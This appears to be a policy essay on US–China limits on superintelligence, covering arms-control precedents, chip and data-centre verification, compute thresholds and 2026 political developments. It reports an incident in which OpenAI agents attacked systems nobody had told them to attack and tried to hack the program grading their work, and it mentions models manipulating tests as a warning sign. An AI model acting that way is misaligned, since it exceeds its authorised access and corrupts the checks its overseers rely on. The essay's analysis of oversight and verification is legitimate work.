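None of this proves that people could not control a superintelligence. But customers and armed forces already use models they control imperfectly, because the failures have so far been tolerable compared with the benefits. Governments may therefore move towards an uncontrollable system through a series of useful ones, each only a little riskier than the last. The owners of biological weapons could see from natural epidemics what an uncontrolled germ could do, but AI developers have no equivalent example.

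### Looking for a substitute

Nixon could easily give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better and also deterred biological attacks. To make superintelligence similarly easy to give up, a substitute would have to provide most of its benefits and protect a state against a rival that built superintelligence in secret.

Controllable AI might provide the benefits. The signatories of the 2025 statement want AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, and Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* for building other kinds of AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. If such tools could find most of the same drugs and materials, a state would lose little of the benefit by giving up AGI and superintelligence, but a medical tool would not defend it against a rival's superintelligence.

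Nuclear weapons might still provide the protection. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power in more hands. If Fearon is right, a country without superintelligence could still deter an attack by one that had it. But it could not use its missiles to stop a rival from getting much richer, or to control an AI that had escaped.

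*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different form of protection, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. That threat might persuade a government that a race was pointless. But it would work only if rivals noticed the project in time and hit the right target, and the sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence in 1969 did not depend on detecting a germ program early or on attacking in peacetime.

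The chip controls Dodge and Hochberg discuss are even less of a substitute. They might keep the United States ahead for five to ten years, but they give China no reason to want less AI.

The most promising combination is controllable AI for benefits and nuclear weapons for protection. We can still only guess whether it would be good enough, whereas Nixon's advisers were comparing two kinds of weapon that already existed.

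### What an official assessment would have to find

The science advisers' 1969 report carried weight because the advisers came from outside the army and recommended a definite course. A comparable study of superintelligence would need experts with no stake in AI companies, access to the companies' unreleased models, and help from military planners who could say what they would do with such a system. It would have to answer at least these questions.

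| Question | Finding that favors giving it up | Finding that favors building it |
|---|---|---|
| Could its owner control it? | Methods of control fail more often as models improve | The methods work even on models that try to evade them |
| What would it do that controllable AI could not? | Little that a government needs | Win wars, or greatly enrich its owner |
| Would a rival's nuclear weapons still deter its owner? | Yes, because enough missiles would survive and get through | No |
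| Could a state find a rival's secret project? | Early enough to respond | Only after it had succeeded |

The first answer matters most. If the experts found that no available method would control a superintelligence, the other benefits would hardly count, and Browne's claim that no state has an interest in it would be right. If they found that control was likely, Dodge and Hochberg would have the better argument, and governments would probably agree only to ban particular uses. The experts would most likely give a wide range of estimates. Ministers would then have to decide how much risk of losing control they could accept, and a government that thought it was losing the race might accept more risk than a government that was ahead.

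The study would also have to say what evidence would change its conclusion. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looked at eight sets of agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none set conditions for ending its limits. The October 2025 statement sets conditions but leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and companies would have a strong motive to announce one early.

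An American study could not settle the matter for China, because Chinese officials would suspect that it was meant to slow their country down, just as Soviet officials believed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. Chinese scientists would have to reach the same conclusion from their own tests, and China's armed forces would have to accept it. Both governments would also need to repeat the work as the technology changed.

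## Whether a limit on AI could be checked

Even if American and Chinese scientists agreed that nobody could control a superintelligence, each government would want to know that the other had stopped building one. The earlier agreements offer three models: Antarctica is open to inspection, states check the ban on orbital weapons with their own satellites and tracking, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no routine checks. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches could probably do without checks, but a limit on training large models would need them because a country that cheated might gain a great deal. Satellites can find the biggest data centers, but someone would have to go inside to learn what the computers were doing.

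### When military and civilian technology look alike

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. They start from a problem described in Vaynman's work with Coe, that inspectors must see enough to catch a cheat without seeing too much else. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and what else they see could do more damage when armed forces and industry use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies by these two factors, some more than once because they changed over time.

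| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed limits | Warships: states agreed limits and relied mostly on their own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Production of nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

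A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States tolerate these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries.

A technology can also move from one category to another. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for warheads and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, its military missiles stood in silos and looked different from its space rockets. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for the 1972 agreement, but Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to this change in the missiles. In the same decade, peaceful and military uses of spacecraft became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

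Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category. Inspectors could tell whether a system was military only by reading its code, which could also expose other weapons and commercial secrets. They suggest that states limit what others do with AI rather than who may have it, though a government could then respond only after the harm was done.

Their argument applies best to a ban on military AI. A limit on training compute would cover every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell military AI from civilian AI. But they would need access to data centers that serve banks, laboratories and armed forces, which could still expose secrets. The theory is also better at predicting whether states can verify an agreement than whether they will sign one, since states signed the 1972 convention even though biotechnology is also in the worst category.

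### Counting chips

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and a secret factory for AI chips is not feasible today. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data center.

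The chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch's catalog of large data centers, which is not meant to be complete, covers about 15 percent of the chips.

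*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two main ways to keep track of a chip after that. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, the chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. This method needs no visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

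A complete count would show how much computing power a country had, but not whether anyone was using it to train a forbidden model.

### Looking for data centers

Researchers often measure a data center by how many Nvidia H100 chips would do the same work. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. Such equipment is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that classifies satellite images identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

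At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data center uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Investigators would also need the local power company to share its records, and a cheating government could prevent that.

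These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Inspecting a training run

Inside a known data center, inspectors could audit computing time. The owner would declare every job, and the inspectors would rerun a sample to see whether it produced the declared results. They would then add up the chip-hours used by the declared jobs and check that the data center had too few left over for a secret training run.

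Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to support such an audit: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They think each could eventually work alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all three. For now, a capable government could probably get round them. An owner might tamper with the chips or write code that looks innocent when inspectors rerun it. Rerunning the code also requires a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of machines, even when there is no processor that both sides trust. It does not address undeclared machines.

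How hard a limit on AI is to check depends on what inspectors have to prove. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares checking that chips only run approved models with checking that training stays under a limit. The second is harder but would let some training continue. For the first, Scher and Thiergart suggest a simple physical barrier, wiring chips together in groups of, say, 128 and giving each group a slow connection to the outside. The connection could carry written answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that many groups would need to train a model together.

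None of the more sophisticated verification tools is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to check. A shutdown is easy to verify, but a closed data center provides none of the controllable AI that might persuade a government to give up superintelligence. The more sophisticated tools therefore matter mainly because they would let states keep using AI.

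Companies have begun to disclose a little voluntarily. In October 2026 the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's staff had at least seen that evidence, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese inspector would presumably see much less than METR did.

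Companies could also publish audited accounts of how much compute they use for research, for safety and for serving customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI development depend on such accounts, because a company could break the rules on computers that nobody was monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, or 60,000 chips out of a million.

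### Interviews and whistleblowers

Secret projects also need people, who could reveal them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers do work that matters at the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including rewards for informants and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

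Governments could use these methods immediately, and could learn things from them that no satellite would reveal. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). But nobody can predict whether or when an informant will come forward. The Soviet germ program ran for almost two decades before Pasechnik defected. A government could also make informants less likely by choosing loyal staff and keeping the project small.

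AI itself may weaken this method, because a secret project will need fewer people who might talk if AI systems do most of the research. Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal objections, but they would first have to find the systems.

### A limit that loses its meaning

Even perfect measurement of compute would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability and compared their scores with the compute used to train them. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. If a model needs $C_0$ operations today, an equally capable one will need

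$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

after *t* years. Suppose that a model needs $10^{26}$ operations now, and that somebody has hidden 10,000 H100s, each doing about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second.

| When training starts | Operations needed | Time on the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $10^{26}$ | About 290 days |
| In one year | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | About 48 days |
| In two years | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | About 8 days |

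At first, investigators would have most of a year to find the site during the run, but two years later they would have about a week. The same improvement would also let a cheat complete the run in about 80 days with only 1,000 H100 chips, which would be much harder to find.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model, and Ho and colleagues had only three families of models from which to estimate that. Their results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, the requirement would fall to $2 \times 10^{24}$ in one year, while with no improvement it would stay the same and a limit would not become outdated.

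Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute limits may already be too loose. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the company's training compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models but not necessarily the largest.

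Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above $10^{27}$ operations. That limit would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models to use ten times as much compute as they did. The draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ is much stricter, but if the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations now would come within the limit in about two and a half years. The hidden cluster in the example could perform $10^{24}$ operations in three days.

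AI models could also keep improving under a fixed limit on compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods could add about 0.3 points a year with no increase in compute. Holding compute constant would therefore have slowed progress by a little less than half.

A treaty could use a measure that tracks ability more closely than compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that it misses what models learn later, during reinforcement learning, when they practice tasks such as writing code. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure loss, whereas they can roughly estimate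 compute from outside using satellites and chip counts.

### Few factories, visible clusters and falling limits

Supporters of a compute limit can reply that a treaty could divide the limit by six each year to offset a sixfold yearly improvement. This would be fairly straightforward in data centers that inspectors already monitor, because they would be watching every chip whatever the limit was. If they were unsure what a site was doing, they could have its power cut.

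The small number of chip makers would help even more. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a cheat would have only the chips it had hidden before the treaty began, and some of those would eventually fail. Investigators would have to do one large search at the start rather than look for new supplies every year.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is even more confident. It argues that inspectors with access to company data, hardware and staff could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. This seems plausible for a data center that inspectors know about, but much less so for a thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse.

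The reply therefore works only if algorithms do not improve faster than the hidden stock wears out. The draft treaty tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but research that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every group of computers that small. Restrictions could still help, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them properly takes more chips. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

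All this favors starting to track chips early. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips investigators would have to find, while the number a cheat would need falls.

### States often sign without checks

Governments have sometimes made arms control agreements without verification. Wan and colleagues, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. Oversight in the others ranged from a right to raise concerns, to self-reporting by states, to verification by an independent body. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

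The figure counts agreements and reveals little about how well they worked or how much the parties gave up. Governments want advanced AI far more than the United States wanted biological weapons in 1972, so the 40 percent is poor evidence that they would limit it on trust. It does suggest that they could make a narrow promise about AI and nuclear weapons before the technology to verify it exists.

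### A trial that could settle the question

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could check a limit on the size of tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment as having helped arms control agreements make progress. There is already some interest in similar work on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, explores what the United States and China could check together.

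The most useful trial would be a contest between two teams. One, with help from an intelligence service, would try to train a harmless model above an agreed limit without getting caught. It might hide 10,000 chips in one round and 1,000 in the next, spread a training run across many small sites, or disguise the run as work for customers in a declared data center. The other team would search with only the powers a treaty would give inspectors. It would also try to steal secrets from the data centers it visited, to test whether a government could safely let inspectors in.

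The teams would have to repeat this often enough to estimate what share of the runs the searchers catch, what share they catch before training finishes, and how many innocent sites they accuse. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, superintelligence is so tempting that the searchers would probably have to catch the great majority of the runs.

The hidden group of 1,000 chips is the crucial test because it could reach the draft treaty's limit in about a month, whereas known data centers can always be shut down. If the searchers regularly found this group in time, even a limit that low would be realistic for now. If they could find only the 10,000-chip site, a treaty would depend on accounting for nearly every chip at the start. If they missed both, no limit on compute would be safe without informants.

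A failure would be more conclusive than a success, because neither government would want to show its rival its best hiding places. Each would have to run harder versions in secret, with its own experts trying to cheat.

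## Who would move first on AI, and what the other side would want

In 1962 Roswell Gilpatric said the United States would keep nuclear weapons out of orbit as long as the Soviet Union did, and in 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. A government that wanted to limit AI could likewise announce a limit and keep it only while its rival did the same, or it could stop regardless of what its rival did. Neither Washington nor Beijing did either in 2026. Their promises, and those of the leading American companies, were mostly about monitoring AI development and talking about it.

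### From the June withdrawal to the December deadlines

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked only for voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

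So a government can hold back one of its own leading companies without a new law. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and applied to models that Anthropic had already trained. There is also no sign that Washington meant it as an offer to Beijing. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework will not reassure Chinese officials, because they cannot read it.

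The next proposals came from the industry. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up work on the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

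Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked for a slowdown.

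In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law. Three deal with risk assessments, testing and evaluators. The other two would limit progress itself, one through general pacing and the other through speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. The essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

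A few days before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. At the summit, which ended on 25 September, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) set the next exchange for November at the latest. It calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the administration's new name for all AI. Trump made the name official four days later in an order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative as saying the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

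On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". The accord sets out four levels of checks on the companies, among them evaluators from outside and independent oversight at board level, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

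The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the same companies agreed to some with the White House's AI task force. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

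| Step in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June | Yes, Anthropic | It kept two finished models off the market for 19 days |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators, September | No, Anthropic volunteered | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No | No |
| White House Accord, September, with its December deadlines | No | Not directly, since the companies set internal standards |
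| Amodei's principles for a law, November | Not unless Congress adopts them | Yes, through the speed limits |

### What a lone slowdown would cost

American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones by some estimates, according to Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed and the follower does not slow at all, a lead of *L* months lasts

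$$\frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. A nine-month lead would disappear in nine months if American companies stopped completely, and in eighteen if they worked at half speed.

Slowing down is therefore less drastic than stopping, but each month of delay still shortens the lead by a month. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could not gain that much time by themselves without falling behind, unless their lead grew first. This reasoning assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

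This makes Nixon's example a bad fit, but Washington might be able to risk a conditional promise like Gilpatric's. It could hold its companies to a limit for six months and renew the limit only if China adopted the same one, so at worst it would lose six months. But Gilpatric could count on American tracking stations to notice a large Soviet force in orbit, and Washington would find it much harder to tell whether a Chinese laboratory had respected a limit on training.

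Going first may already have worked a little among American companies. Anthropic promised in mid-September to admit outside evaluators, and by the end of the month six companies were being asked to use them under the accord. But the government may have been responding more to the Hugging Face incident than to Anthropic. Amodei says good practices spread when new employees tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then copy the practices, but nothing like that would influence the Chinese government.

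### What Beijing would want

China's official statements favor human control of AI but don't promise any limit on it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the main points on AI from Beijing's account of the summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The account says that the two countries can continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI "must be kept under human control". The last phrase echoes what Xi and President Biden said about nuclear weapons in 2024.

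Beijing has its own reasons to worry about AI. In 2021 an official Chinese paper on military AI warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. But China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and a government with that ambition is unlikely to accept a treaty that keeps it behind.

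*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that Washington be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and use that threat to obtain limits on both sides.

Mahmood also argues from history that states have agreed to limit strategic weapons either when they were roughly equal or when the weaker one decided it could not win. Yet he says American policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. China makes only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and most of what it has comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. If Washington cut off that access, the reasoning goes, China would want to settle before the terms got worse.

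A longer lead would strengthen the American threat, but it would also give the United States less reason to bargain. In Daniel Deudney's account of the space treaty, the superpowers gave up claims to the Moon because neither knew who would land first. A government two years ahead in AI might see no need to guard against losing, and Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that it would ever slow down. Unequal limits can also be fragile, even when a weaker state signs them. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five of Britain's or America's in the naval treaty of 1922, and in 1934 it announced that it was leaving.

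The form of the limit matters as much as the timing. If each side slowed by the same proportion, China would stay second. If both accepted the same ceiling on capability, China could catch up within about a year of American companies reaching that ceiling. China is more likely to accept an equal ceiling, but the United States would then lose its lead.

American officials who believed that nobody could control AI above the ceiling would see little loss in letting China catch up below it. Officials who expected to control such AI would be giving up the advantage they hoped to gain from it, and would probably refuse. The dispute over parity therefore can't be settled separately from the dispute over whether superintelligence can be controlled.

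### Warning signs and a hotline

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, wants to avoid bargaining over who leads. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that neither country can safely restrain itself while the other races ahead. But neither gains from losing control of its AI or from a biological or cyber catastrophe, so she thinks they could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, they would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Inspectors would not have to catch every violation, as long as cheating was risky and costly enough that complying made more sense.

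This is appealing because nobody has to give up anything on the day of signing, which was nearly true of the ban on orbital weapons. But some of the signs had arguably appeared already. Amodei was describing a sharp rise in AI's contribution to AI research, and the OpenAI agents had tried to hack their grader. The two governments would have to set their thresholds above the present level or start by slowing AI development.

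Most of the signs would also appear first inside companies, where a rival cannot see them. As soon as one appeared, the dispute over which country would be in second place would resume. American companies would probably reach a threshold first. If only they had to stop, China would overtake them, and if everyone had to stop, China would do so while it was behind. Wagman's scheme postpones that dispute until there is more evidence of danger, which might make it easier to settle but might also leave very little time to settle it.

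Lonergan expects less from the September agreements. They have no enforcement or verification, so she does not count them as arms control. She thinks they are better understood as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help each rival see what the other is doing and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. After the Hugging Face incident, it is realistic to think that an American company's agents could break into a Chinese network. A working channel would let Washington explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

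But such a channel carries only what governments choose to share, and a government may not know what has happened inside a company. The Antarctic Treaty's members are legally required to report their expeditions, but most have not done so reliably. Talks can still make a limit easier to agree. Raymond Garthoff's private assurance about inspection in 1963 probably helped Moscow accept the ban on orbital weapons, but Kennedy had already decided to seek it. Neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a specific limit on AI that their officials could discuss in the new dialogue.

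### What the alarm of September achieved

Opinion among the people who run AI companies shifted quickly in September 2026, although AI had not caused a disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that companies were racing to build AI that can improve itself. Amodei's essay appeared days later, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development. Wagman had thought it fair to suspect that companies asking for a slowdown were protecting their position, but found this harder to believe after Coxon left. Mahmood also attributes the shift to evidence that people had tried to use Claude for bioweapons research and to steadily growing public anxiety.

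It is harder to say how far the public moved. The Future of Life Institute's poll found a majority of Americans against building superintelligence for now, but the institute campaigns for that position. It also released the poll eleven months before Coxon resigned, so the events of September cannot have created that majority. They may have made people care more about the issue, but measuring that would take polls that asked the same questions before and after.

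The policies that followed were mild. The accord, which came about two weeks after Amodei's essay, spread the idea of outside checks from one company to six. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On the day of the accord, OpenAI introduced products meant to make its AI more independent. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

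Alarm without a disaster has so far led to more scrutiny of AI companies but almost no restraint. The strictest measure of the year, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, came three months before the September alarm, so the alarm did not cause it.

### A step that would show a bargain is possible

The Soviet Union showed that it had changed its mind on orbital weapons in 1963, when it dropped its demand about American bases. An equivalent sign on AI would have to be a concession by one government that its rival could see. A second round of talks would not be enough, and neither would another statement in favor of human control, because both governments already say they want that.

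The most informative step would combine Gilpatric's condition with some access. Either government could order its companies to keep training below a stated ceiling for six months and invite the other side's experts to watch one large data center throughout. It would announce in advance that it would renew the order only if the other government did the same. Washington has shown that it can take finished models off the market, but a ceiling on training would probably need a law like the one Amodei proposes. By opening a data center, Beijing would show foreigners how one of its leading companies works, which would be stronger evidence of its intentions than anything it said at the summit.

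A rival that replied by matching both the ceiling and the inspections would be ready to bargain. One that accepted the ceiling but refused inspectors would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1972, and nobody should rely on its promise. If China accepted inspectors but rejected the ceiling, it would most likely be because it was unwilling to stop while it was behind, and negotiators would then have to discuss chips and an equal limit before anything else.
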